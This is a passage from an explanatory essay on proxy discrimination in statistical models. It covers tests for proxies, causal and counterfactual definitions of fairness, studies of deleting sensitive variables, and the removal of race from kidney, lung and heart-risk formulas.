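Removing the obvious proxies only partly hides a sensitive variable. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, predicted sex from the older census records with an AUC of 0.94. They then removed age, race, marital status and every input whose correlation with a sensitive variable exceeded 0.35. That left six inputs, including education, occupation and weekly working hours, but the AUC was still 0.80. Accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, compared with 68% for always guessing "male". If the scores follow bell curves, R-squared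 fell from roughly 60% to 25%.

The same study shows why a weak result from one model proves little. On the German credit records, two kinds of tree-based model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.71, while a neural network scored 0.51, hardly better than chance. The test set had only 100 people, so these figures are imprecise. Still, someone who had tried only the neural network would have concluded that the inputs reveal almost nothing about sex. Any one model's score is therefore a minimum estimate of how much the inputs reveal, because a better model might predict more accurately.

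### Why averages miss small groups

Many companies check inputs one at a time, often by their correlation with the sensitive variable. Sharma simulated an input to show what this check can miss. A fifth of the people in the data belong to a protected group. In one narrow band near the middle of the input's range, which holds a tenth of the people, 83% are members. Everywhere else, 13% are. The correlation between the input and membership is only 0.02, because correlation measures a steady rise or fall, and here the share of members rises and then falls back. Ranking people by the input gives an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. But a decision tree could easily separate the band from the rest, and with that split the input explains about 27% of the variance in membership.

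Even a measure that accounts for such bands can miss a rare value. In another of Sharma's simulations, a yes-or-no fact is true of 1% of the people, and in the strong version 83% of those people are members. The R-squared is only about 2.5%, because the fact doesn't help predict membership for the other 99%. For people with the rare value, the model can move the prediction 83% of the way from the figure for non-members to the figure for members, even though deleting the sensitive variable would seem to work almost perfectly if judged by the average.

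### A test for the most revealing part of an input

Sharma proposes judging an input by its most revealing part. He works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test divides the input into regions. If the input is a category, such as occupation, each value is a region. If it is a number, the analyst can sort people by it and split them into, say, ten equal-sized regions. The test flags the input as a proxy if the share of people in any region who belong to the group, P(d=1|region), reaches a threshold T.

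One threshold for all groups would not work well. Let π be the share of group members in the whole population, and B the number of times a member is as likely as a non-member to fall into the region. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership inside the region are

B · π/(1 − π).

A threshold of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. For a group that makes up half the population, the starting odds are even, so the region has to supply evidence of B = 19. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, it has to supply B of about 614. For a majority of 80%, 4.75 is enough. Hardly any input would ever count as a proxy for a small minority. Sharma therefore fixes B and works out the threshold for each group:

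T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for a group of 3%.

The organisation has to choose B, and its choice can determine whether a revealing input passes the test. In the imaginary hospital, doctors prescribed an inhaler to 90% of the asthmatics and 5% of the other patients, so a prescription has B = 18. It would just pass at B = 19, although it alone preserved 56% of the asthma effect. Sharma suggests using inputs that lenders already accept as a guide, such as credit scores, which also differ between groups. This gives practitioners a reference point, but it builds current practice into the standard.

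The test also depends on the size of the regions. If every region held one person, the share of members would be 0% or 100%, and the test would flag everything. Sharma recommends using a cautious lower estimate of each share to avoid flagging small regions by chance. Estimated race data cause the opposite error. If the estimate is 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else, a region with 95% members appears to have 86%, so the analyst has to lower the threshold. Race estimates that come from addresses are also unsuitable for testing a postcode this way.

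On the older census records, with B = 19, the test flags "husband" as a proxy for men, and "wife" and work as a domestic servant as proxies for women. Only 242 people are domestic servants, but 94% of them are women, and the AUC for predicting sex from this job alone is 0.50. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, who make up 3% of the data, the test flags birth in the Philippines, China, India and several other countries. Mutual information, a common measure of average association, ranks birth in the United States above all of these, even though 99% of the people born there are not Asian or Pacific Islander.

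### Adjusting an input instead of dropping it

Companies usually drop a flagged input and lose whatever else it had to offer. Sharma adds a correction to it instead:

adjusted input = original input + g(the other inputs).

The function g is a small neural network or a set of decision trees. It is trained to find corrections that lower the highest share of group members in any region, with a penalty on large corrections to keep the adjusted input close to the original. Because people switch regions abruptly, training uses an approximation in which each person belongs partly to several regions. Training needs the sensitive variable, but applying g to a new person does not. The final model receives the adjusted input along with the other inputs.

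In simulated data, the method brought every flagged input below the threshold. When a flagged input strongly predicted the outcome, adjusting it preserved 68% to 90% of the AUC that the model would have lost if the input had been dropped.

Sharma also tried the method on a 2018 census survey from California, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", because this group makes up 12% of the people but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Dropping education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. At a middle setting, the neural network reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the AUC gain from education. Adding random noise did much worse, losing the entire gain by the time it had reduced the share to 20%. The test flagged education only because it used a low standard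 of evidence, B = 3. At B = 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and education's 29% would have been far below it.

A more serious limit is that the method examines one input at a time, as Sharma acknowledges for the test. Several inputs can each pass and still reveal the group when combined, like the two questions whose answers differ only for group members.

With the adjuster, the final model receives both the adjusted input and all the inputs that determine the correction. A flexible enough model can compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original input exactly. Together, the inputs still reveal as much about the group as they did before, and P(d=1|x) is unchanged for everyone. This may be one reason the model keeps so much of its accuracy. The adjustment makes the information harder for a simple model to use and lets the adjusted input pass a test that checks inputs one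 at a time, but it doesn't remove redundant encoding.

### Recoverable does not mean used

A high score from the second model shows that the remaining inputs contain information about the sensitive variable, but not that the first model uses that information. In the chest X-rays, sex can be predicted almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Yet when *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tests a disease-detection network on these images, the share of sick patients the network detects differs by only about one percentage point between men and women.

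The researchers then relabelled a fifth of the sick women in the training data as healthy, and the gap grew to 9 points. When they relabelled all the sick women, it grew to 48. The images revealed sex equally well in every version, but sex now helped to predict the labels, so using it reduced the model's training error. In the newer census survey, where ethnicity is much harder to recover, the most extreme relabelling increased the gap only from 5 points to 9, and that increase could be due to chance. These results fit the algebra, in which the unwanted effect depends both on how well the inputs predict d and on how much d adds to the prediction of the outcome.

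Cornacchia and colleagues try to detect directly whether a model uses what its inputs reveal about sex. They take people whom the model has rejected and change their inputs slightly until it accepts them. They then use a second model, which predicts sex, to classify each altered profile as male or female. On the older census records, where acceptance means a predicted income above $50,000, they tested seven ordinary models and three trained to reduce bias. With one method of altering the inputs, 77% to 81% of the women's altered profiles were classified as male under the ordinary models, while only 7% to 10% of the men's were classified as female. Another method gave a similar contrast. Under the three models trained to reduce bias, the first method led to 25% to 57% of women's profiles being classified as male and 25% to 64% of men's as female.

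Cornacchia and colleagues interpret the wide gap under the ordinary models as a sign of hidden discrimination, and it may be one. But longer working hours both make a profile look more male and raise income for reasons unrelated to sex. A model that used working hours only for those reasons could produce the same pattern.

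## Which part of a correlated input's influence is undesired?

Working hours help to predict income because people who work longer usually earn more. They may also help because men work longer hours on average and employers pay men more for the same work. A company that wants to remove the influence of sex from an income model must decide how much of the weight on working hours to cut. It may object only to the part that stands in for sex, or to all of it, on the grounds that women work fewer paid hours because they do more of the childcare.

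A request to remove the influence of a sensitive variable can therefore mean at least four things. It can mean that the prediction should stay the same when only that variable changes, that no other input should stand in for it, that the variable should have no influence through routes someone disapproves of, or that the groups should get equal predictions on average. Each of these goals has its own formula and test for a finished model.

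### How an input becomes correlated with the sensitive variable

Researchers often draw their assumptions about causes as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The diagram shows how an input is connected to the sensitive variable, d, and why the input predicts the outcome.

Sometimes d causes the input, as when a patient receives a treatment because of asthma. In other cases, something else causes both. A child's race depends on the parents' race, and in a segregated city so does the child's postcode, but neither the child's race nor the postcode causes the other. An input can also be correlated with d merely because of who is in the data. For example, age and sex are correlated among an insurer's customers if it happens to attract young women and older men.

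Whether the input affects the outcome is a separate question. Height affects the outcome in basketball because tall players reach closer to the basket. In the imaginary hospital, the inhaler prescription predicted survival only because it indicated asthma, and had no effect on survival. Height is also partly an effect of sex, so it carries some of the influence of sex as well as affecting the outcome itself. Most of the disagreement is about inputs like height.

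### No direct effect

A model's predictions, written ŷ, show no direct effect of d if

ŷ(x, d=1) = ŷ(x, d=0)

for all values of the remaining inputs x. To check this, an analyst changes d in each person's record, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a summary figure called the Unfairness Score, which is the share of people whose predicted label would change.

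A model trained without d always passes this check, because its input has no entry for d. The check therefore cannot detect any effect of d that remains after deletion.

A test that changes only the sensitive variable can also judge two models differently when they make the same decision about every real person. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* proves that such pairs of models exist whenever the data contain a proxy, as the paper defines it. In its version of the German credit records, all the applicants who are single and want a car loan are men. One rule could accept single people who want a car loan and another could accept only single men who want one, and both would make the same decisions about these applicants. But changing "male" to "female" on a record can change the decision only under the second rule.

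### No stand-ins

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys researchers' definitions of a proxy and finds that they combine a few elements. Some are statistical, such as how well an input predicts d and whether the final predictions vary with d. Others are causal, such as whether the input affects the prediction, and whether it does so because of its connection to d. Intentions can matter too, for instance if a lender uses postcode in order to exclude a racial group. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is clearly right and that the term covers several related concerns.

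Treating every input correlated with a sensitive variable as a proxy would include inputs that are useful for other reasons. One of Tschantz's examples is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is associated with race. The test helps a model predict sickle-cell anaemia because the allele causes the disease, so it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race. In another example, a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, and a model predicts which exit of the building each visitor will want to use. The locker room reveals a visitor's sex, but it helps the model predict the exit because of its location.

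*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) says a model uses a proxy for d if some intermediate step inside it is strongly associated with d and affects the output. In its example, a bank knows applicants' postcodes but not their race. If the bank lends only in white areas, it uses a proxy. If it selects postcodes in a way that is unrelated to race, it does not, even though it could have worked out race from them. A more devious bank lends in white areas and also makes offers to people with little interest in a loan, who will probably decline. Both racial groups then get offers at the same rate, but the bank still sorts people by race. This bank is hard to tell apart from the harmless one without seeing how the model reaches its decisions.

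Yeom and colleagues turn the idea into formulas for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of inputs. They define a part P of the model as any sum that includes between 0% and 100% of each weighted input, and calculate

association = Cov(P,d)² / (Var(P) · Var(d))

influence = Var(P) / Var(ŷ).

The model fails if any part exceeds a chosen threshold on both measures. Yeom and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The sensitive variable was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. One part, made from 58 of the inputs, had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, while the best single input had an association of only 0.73. In their reconstruction of a Chicago police risk score, any part with an association of at least 0.05 had an influence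 below 0.01.

Both definitions would still flag the sickle-cell test if its association with race were strong enough. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable. Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt one input, such as gang membership in the Chicago model.

Another check uses the comparison behind Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination. The analyst trains the model with and without d and compares the weights on x. The difference is the part of the weight that stands in for d, and for a single input it equals c · Cov(x,d)/Var(x). Adding race to the model would leave the weight on the sickle-cell test unchanged, while adding asthma would reduce the weight on the inhaler prescription to zero.

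One weakness, Tschantz points out, is that some training methods divide the weight between inputs that carry the same information. If two inputs are identical, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives each half the weight it would get alone. Each would then look like a proxy for the other, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which one matters.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) suggests removing an input that is correlated with sex and seeing whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, an employer can do without the input. This is a sensible way to find unnecessary inputs, but a fall in accuracy does not show that the input's influence is acceptable. Removing the inhaler column from the imaginary hospital's model would reduce accuracy because the column is a proxy for asthma.

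### No effect along disapproved paths

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their admission rate was slightly higher than men's after adjusting for department. In a causal diagram, one path runs from sex to department choice to admission. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls department choice a resolving variable if people accept its influence as non-discriminatory. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects might not accept that influence.

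Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two default attitudes. A sceptic objects to every path from the sensitive variable to the prediction unless it passes through an approved variable, while a more lenient person accepts every path unless it passes through a variable someone has labelled a proxy, such as a name. Even when they use the same diagram, they can disagree about the paths nobody has discussed.

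To measure the influence along each path, statisticians compare imagined outcomes. Take one variable m on the path from d to the outcome y. Write y(1, m(0)) for the outcome if d were 1 while m kept the value it would have had with d at 0, and y(1) and y(0) for the outcomes if d were 1 or 0 and m followed. Then

direct effect = E[y(1, m(0))] − E[y(0)]

indirect effect = E[y(1)] − E[y(1, m(0))].

The two add up to the total effect. With several such variables, an analyst can set d to 1 along the disapproved paths and to 0 along the others. The average difference between the resulting outcome and y(0) is called a path-specific effect, and a fair model should bring it close to zero.

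In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) give the example of a construction agency that knows applicants' sex, number of children and strength test results. They disapprove of the direct path from sex to hiring and the path through children, but accept the path through strength. For an accounting job, they would also reject the path through a fitness test. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes that deleting the sensitive variable completely removes its direct effect. But if several paths are unfair, every input that the sensitive variable affects must be deleted too, which may seriously reduce accuracy.

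Nabi and Shpitser tried their method on the COMPAS criminal records. They considered race's influence through prior convictions acceptable and its direct influence undesired. They estimated that changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. They then trained a model that kept this figure between 0.95 and 1.05. It was right in 66.4% of cases, compared with 67.8% for an unrestricted model and 64.0% for one without race.

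Nabi and Shpitser also estimated a direct effect of 2.1 for the company's own risk scores. The company's model does not use race, so a check that changes only the race entry would find no effect. If the estimate is right, race must influence the scores through inputs that are missing from Nabi and Shpitser's diagram. An effect is "direct" only in the sense that it passes through none of the variables the analyst listed.

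Kilbertus and colleagues give a condition for a chosen proxy p. A model shows no proxy discrimination if the distribution of its predictions would stay the same whichever value someone assigned to p:

P(ŷ | do(p=0)) = P(ŷ | do(p=1)).

The word "do" means setting the value from outside, as in an experiment, and letting everything downstream adjust. Suppose that employers' reactions to a certain kind of name have cost applicants two years of work experience on average. Deleting the name from the data leaves this loss in the experience column. If x is experience and β is the effect of the name on it, a linear model meets the condition when it has the form

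ŷ = λ(x − βp).

Here β is −2, so the model adds the two lost years back. But this correction requires both the name and its causal effect on experience. That effect may differ from the average gap in experience between people with different names, because race can affect experience in other ways too.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a stricter standard that in its basic form allows no path at all. For every person, the distribution of predictions should be the same as if that person had belonged to the other group:

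P(ŷ(d←0) = v | x, d) = P(ŷ(d←1) = v | x, d) for every value v.

To check this, an analyst uses the person's record to infer background factors that d does not affect, such as talent. The analyst then changes d, recalculates every input that d affects and runs the model on the new record. The check for a direct effect holds those inputs fixed instead.

Kusner and colleagues applied the standard to data on 21,790 US law students. They assumed that race and sex affect admission test scores and earlier grades, subtracted the part of each that race and sex predict, and used the remainder to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that included them.

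### Equal predictions across groups

Demographic parity requires no causal diagram. For decisions, where ŷ = 1 is favourable, the condition is

P(ŷ=1 | d=1) = P(ŷ=1 | d=0).

For numerical predictions, analysts often compare the group averages instead. This requires records of d but not access to the model's internals.

The devious bank satisfies parity because it makes offers to both groups at the same rate. Yeom and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone "repairs" a discriminatory policing model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the two groups' averages match. The members whose scores stay the same are no better off. Harmless models can also fail parity, such as one that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from the genetic test, because the disease is more common in some groups than in others.

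*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same, since a counterfactually fair model satisfies parity and a trivial change makes a model with parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) disagrees. Silva, who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, points out that for any model with parity, someone can construct a causal story that fits the data and under which the model is counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that counterfactual fairness implies parity under certain conditions, such as when the record reveals the background factors exactly. Silva has the better argument about the definitions, because counterfactual fairness concerns how a model treats individuals,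 which parity between groups does not measure. For example, a lender could favour half of all women and penalise the other half equally without changing the overall rate for women.

### Two models for the same drivers

Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose customers include members of a racial group that likes red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars too, but members of the group are no more aggressive than anyone else. The following numbers come from a simplified version of their case.

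A score x from 0 to 2 measures how flashy a customer's car is. Membership of the group adds one point and aggressive driving adds another. Aggressive drivers cost the insurer $100 each in claims, and the others cost nothing. The four combinations of membership and aggression are equally common. The insurer can see the car and may know who is a member, but it cannot see aggression. A regression of claims on x alone predicts 50x dollars, and one that also includes membership d (1 for members, 0 for others) predicts 100x − 100d.

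| Driver | x | True cost | Model without membership | Model with membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, calm | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Non-member, aggressive | 1 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Member, calm | 1 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Member, aggressive | 2 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The two models get nearly opposite results:

| Check | Model without membership | Model with membership |
|---|---|---|
| Change membership only | Passes | Fails, price changes by $100 |
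| Look for an influential part associated with membership | Fails | Fails |
| Change membership and let the car change too | Fails, price changes by $50 | Passes |
| Compare average prices | Fails, $75 for members and $25 for others | Passes, $50 for both |

The model with membership subtracts the point that membership adds to the car score. This leaves only aggression, so the model predicts every driver's cost exactly. If the model omits membership, the insurer charges calm members for aggression they don't have. The model with membership fails the search for parts because its membership term is perfectly associated with d, even though that term cancels the association in the car score. An insurer that may not use race to set prices could not use this model, even if its prices were fair.

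### Disputed diagrams and changes of race

Which of the two insurance models is preferable depends on what causes the differences in claims. Suppose instead that flashy cars cause accidents, so each point adds $100 in claims, while members drive any given car more safely, which saves $100. The table of drivers' scores and costs would be the same. But an insurer that approves of pricing by car and disapproves of pricing by race would have reason to charge $100 per point and ignore the saving from members' safer driving, and so charge members more.

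Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on observed data can always determine whether a sensitive variable influences a model in a disapproved way, even if everyone agrees on which variables are acceptable. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experimental data on every variable generally can't falsify the equations behind their individual-level comparisons.

They reply that a diagram at least puts the assumptions where others can criticise them. They also mention a method for making a model approximately fair under several competing diagrams at once. When an unmeasured common cause makes a path-specific effect impossible to calculate, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring that cause, limiting a larger effect that includes the disapproved path, or calculating bounds. Limiting the larger effect only works if all its paths affect the outcome in the same direction. They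 reject deleting arrows until the calculation becomes possible, because a model that is fair under a false diagram may still be unfair in the world. Yeom and colleagues avoid diagrams by treating any association with d as suspect, but they must then decide which associations to excuse.

Another objection is that "the same person with another race" has no clear meaning. The imagined person might have a different name, a different skin colour, or different parents and a different childhood. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that an analyst must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

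Kusner and colleagues answer that a change of race is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which are possible. For example, researchers have changed the race an employer perceives by sending résumés that are identical except for the name. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise prefer to imagine changing a proxy such as a name. These replies narrow the question, because swapping names can show how an employer reacts to an applicant but not how a segregated school affected the applicant's grades. Anyone who also wants to remove the school's influence still has to estimate it from a disputed diagram.

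### Credit history, height and asthma

Lenders value a long credit history, and young people cannot have one. Age may also affect repayment in other ways, for instance if older people have steadier incomes. Deleting age from the model removes its direct effect on the prediction. Suppose each extra year of history lowers the predicted risk of default by 0.1 percentage points in a model that includes age, and by 0.3 points once age is deleted. The extra 0.2 points stand in for age. Someone who objects only to judging people by their age would remove those 0.2 points and keep the other 0.1.

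Others may think it unfair to penalise young people for not having had time to build a record. They object to the path from age through credit history, so they also object to the remaining 0.1 points. Under counterfactual fairness, the lender would compare each applicant's history with what is normal at that age. Demographic parity would require equal approval rates for young and old, even if their incomes differed.

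For a mixed basketball team, most people would accept that sex affects selection through height. A model that selects tall players will choose more men and fail demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form would require the model to use height relative to the average for each sex, so a woman of 1.85 metres could rank above a man of 1.90 metres. It is more useful here to check whether height is also standing in for something else that differs between the sexes, such as strength. If the weight on height falls when sex is added to the model, it probably is, and the coach could then measure strength directly.

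The usual preference is reversed for asthma. Doctors want the model to include the direct effect of the disease, which they believe raises the risk of death, but not the indirect effect through the prompt and intensive care that asthmatics received in the past. Of the four targets, only the path-based one can specify this, by allowing the direct path and excluding the path through care. Deleting the asthma variable removes the direct effect that the doctors want to keep, and demographic parity rules out the higher average risk that they expect for asthmatics.

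The formulas for direct and indirect effects describe what the doctors want, but the doctors can't calculate these effects from the data, because different values fit the records equally well. In the imaginary hospital, 6% of asthmatics and 12% of other patients died. If 18% of the asthmatics would have died with ordinary care, the disease adds 6 percentage points to their death rate and the special care takes away 12. If 15% would have died, the disease adds 3 points and the care takes away 9.

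The Pittsburgh data lacked a complete record of treatment, but even a complete record would not help if every asthmatic had received the special care, because the data would include no asthmatics who went without it. A hospital that wants the model to reflect the risk of untreated asthma has to estimate that risk from another source, such as its doctors' judgement.

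## Does deleting the variable help at all, and can it do harm?

Deleting the variable cannot produce the pneumonia model that the doctors want. An employment office or a lender may have a simpler goal, such as a smaller gap between men and women in its decisions, and deletion sometimes achieves that with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Smaller gaps at almost the same accuracy

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they included a sensitive variable. Two of the datasets were large sets of US census records, where the models predicted either employment or an income above $50,000 and the sensitive variables were sex and race. The third contained the records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers, where the sensitive variables were gender and citizenship. Some models were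 logistic regressions and others were boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees.

Deletion never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it. It shrank the gap between groups in favourable decisions by roughly 15% to 80%, and by around 20% for race in the American data.

The gap can change this much because many people are close to the cut-off. Suppose a model accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of a high income. Among 100 people with a 48% chance, rejecting them all produces 48 mistakes and accepting them all produces 52. Switching from rejection to acceptance adds only four mistakes but changes the decision for all 100 people.

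Logistic regression can exaggerate a group difference near the cut-off. When sex is an input, the model adds the same amount to every man's score before converting the score into a probability. An amount that raises a probability from 90% to 95% also raises one from 50% to 68%, so the same addition has a modest effect for people with high scores and a large one for people near the cut-off. On the census income records, the logistic regression that included sex produced a gap far larger than the real 15-point difference between the shares of men and women with high incomes.

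Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with New York data and a model that uses only education and sex. The model classified men as high earners if they had at least an associate's degree, but women only if they had at least a master's. It classified 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women as high earners. With sex removed from the model, the figures were 38.9% for men and 44.9% for women, who were more often highly educated. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

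Deleting a variable does much less when the remaining inputs reveal it. In the older census records, Ghili and colleagues found that deletion barely changed the gap between men and women.

Höltgen and Oliver also reconstructed a system that Austria's employment service had designed but not yet used. The system sorts job seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment and offers costly training only to those at medium risk. The published model lowered women's scores and lowered them further for care duties, which it counted only for women. It rated 5% of women and 3% of men too high-risk for training.

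The Austrian data were not available, so Höltgen and Oliver applied a similar rule to the Swiss job seekers. Boosted trees that included gender rated 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men too high-risk, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Removing gender changed these figures to 6.1% and 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points, and lowered the AUC only from 0.700 to 0.697. With logistic regression, removing gender reduced the gap from 0.7 to 0.2 points and left the AUC at 0.680.

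They recommend testing models both with and without the variable, and do not conclude that deletion is enough for fairness or should be the default. They did not compare deletion with other remedies, such as changing the cut-off. They also caution that predicting who will stay unemployed does not show who would benefit from training.

### When deletion widens the gap

Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, obtained the opposite result for the Gradient Institute with artificial hiring records. Their logistic regression used experience and gender to predict whether a company would hire an applicant. Women made up about a third of the applicants and had less experience on average. When the model included gender, 27% of the applicants it selected were women, and it was right in 77% of cases. Without gender, the share of women fell to 17% and accuracy to 74%.

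The original model had given men a negative weight. Many suitable women in the data had less experience than equally suitable men, so experience was a misleading measure of suitability unless the model also included gender. With gender deleted, the model passed over suitable women and selected unsuitable men. Reid and O'Callaghan invented the data, so the example shows that deletion can cause this harm but not how often it does.

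Whether deletion narrows or widens a gap depends on the direction of the direct effect. Let D be the part of the gap that comes from the remaining inputs' own effects, and c the direct effect of the sensitive variable, and suppose that c is the same size for everyone. Then

gap with the variable = D + c

gap after deletion = D + R²c.

The second line uses the earlier result that deletion shrinks the variable's part of the gap from c to R²c, which removes (1 − R²)c from the gap. This narrows the gap if c has the same sign as D and widens it if c was partly offsetting D.

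Suppose women applying for a job average four years less experience than men, and each year adds 5 points to an applicant's predicted score, so experience puts women 20 points behind on average. Suppose also that experience accounts for 25% of the variation in sex. One employer has marked women down by 12 points compared with men of equal experience, while at another, women are 12 points better than men of equal experience.

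| | Effect of experience | Direct effect of being a woman | Gap with sex in the model | Gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer marks women down | −20 | −12 | −32 | −23 |
| Women are better than their experience suggests | −20 | +12 | −8 | −17 |

Deletion removes 9 of the 12 points in both cases, which helps women at the first employer and hurts them at the second. Deletion can even reverse the gap, as it did in New York, if the direct effect is larger than the effect of the other inputs and in the opposite direction.

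An employer that has records of applicants' sex can find out which case applies by training the model with and without that variable and comparing the results. The law may still forbid the employer from using the more accurate model, even if that model selects more women.

### Race and kidney function

American medical bodies have removed race from several widely used formulas, which provides a large-scale test of deletion. One formula uses the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Creatinine levels are higher on average in Black Americans than in other Americans, so a 2009 equation raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%.

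One way to remove race from the equation is to drop this increase for Black patients and leave the rest unchanged, which treats them as if they were not Black. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that this would raise the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, or 981,038 more people.

In 2021, researchers instead refitted the whole equation without race, which is deletion in the strict sense. A US task force recommended the new version for all laboratories, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Refitting spreads the error over everyone, because the new estimates fall between those that suit Black patients and those that suit other patients. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites an estimate that the new equation lowers the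 number of Americans classified as having chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million.

*Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) gives the case for removing the race term, which overestimated Black patients' kidney function and could delay their referral to a specialist or for a transplant. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* makes the case for keeping it. Under the 2009 equation, the same estimate corresponded to nearly the same measured kidney function in Black and other patients, but under the race-free 2021 equation it corresponds to quite different values.

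Evidence from England supports part of each position. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026) found the 2021 creatinine equation less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. But dropping the race factor from the older equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black patients, so a correction derived from American data may not suit Black people elsewhere.

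The study found no evidence of a difference between ethnic groups for equations that use cystatin C, a blood protein whose level appears not to depend on race. Using cystatin C is the best answer to the dispute so far, because this better measurement makes the race term unnecessary. However, the test costs more than the creatinine test, and fewer laboratories offer it.

### Race and lung function

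Doctors interpret a breathing test by comparing the result with the normal range for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for this range also included race, which lowered the range for Black patients. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in April 2023.

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023) compared test results with and without race in 8,431 patients. Removing race raised the share of Black patients classified as having restrictive impairment, meaning lungs that hold too little air, from 26.8% to 37.5%. The share of white patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%. Such changes can help or harm the same person because they affect both disability payments to veterans and eligibility for jobs such as firefighting, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new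 race-free lung function calculator*. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the published projections, according to the same article.

Studies of accuracy seem to disagree because they measure different things. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) found that equations for normal lung function fit the data worse without race, and suggests that race-neutral norms may lead to overdiagnosis in Black people. But *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (2023) found that including race was no better at explaining breathlessness or damage visible on CT scans. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality in different racial groups.

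These findings are compatible. Race may help predict how much air a person without diagnosed disease can breathe out, but this does not make a low value harmless. If pollution or poor care has reduced the lung function of a whole group, a separate norm for that group will classify the damage as normal. The evidence on symptoms and deaths therefore matters more than the fit of the norms, and it favours removing race.

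### Race and heart disease

The PREVENT equations, published in 2023, estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. They omit race, which the previous equations included. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, Diao, Shi and colleagues applied both sets to a national sample of 7,765 adults. PREVENT lowered the average predicted risk from 9.0% to 4.6%. If doctors kept the existing treatment thresholds, 14.3 million fewer people would receive or qualify for cholesterol-lowering statins. Eligibility fell by 9.9% among Black adults and 8.0% among white adults. The researchers projected that the loss of statins and blood-pressure drugs could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

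Removing race can explain little of this fall. The new estimates were roughly 43% of the old ones overall and 41% for Black people, so they fell almost as much for everyone else. PREVENT also uses newer data and adds kidney function. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (2025) notes that PREVENT also includes a measure of deprivation in the patient's postcode, which may carry some information about race.

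The new equations appear to be more accurate in every racial and ethnic group. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) compared both sets in 298,276 patients. Both ranked people by risk about equally well, but the old equations substantially overestimated the risk in every group, while the new ones came close to the observed rates. Specialists quoted by Healio (2024) responded to the projected loss of treatment by saying that future guidelines need new thresholds to go with the new equations. That seems right, since a threshold chosen for inflated estimates will exclude too many people once the estimates are accurate.

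### Race and bowel cancer

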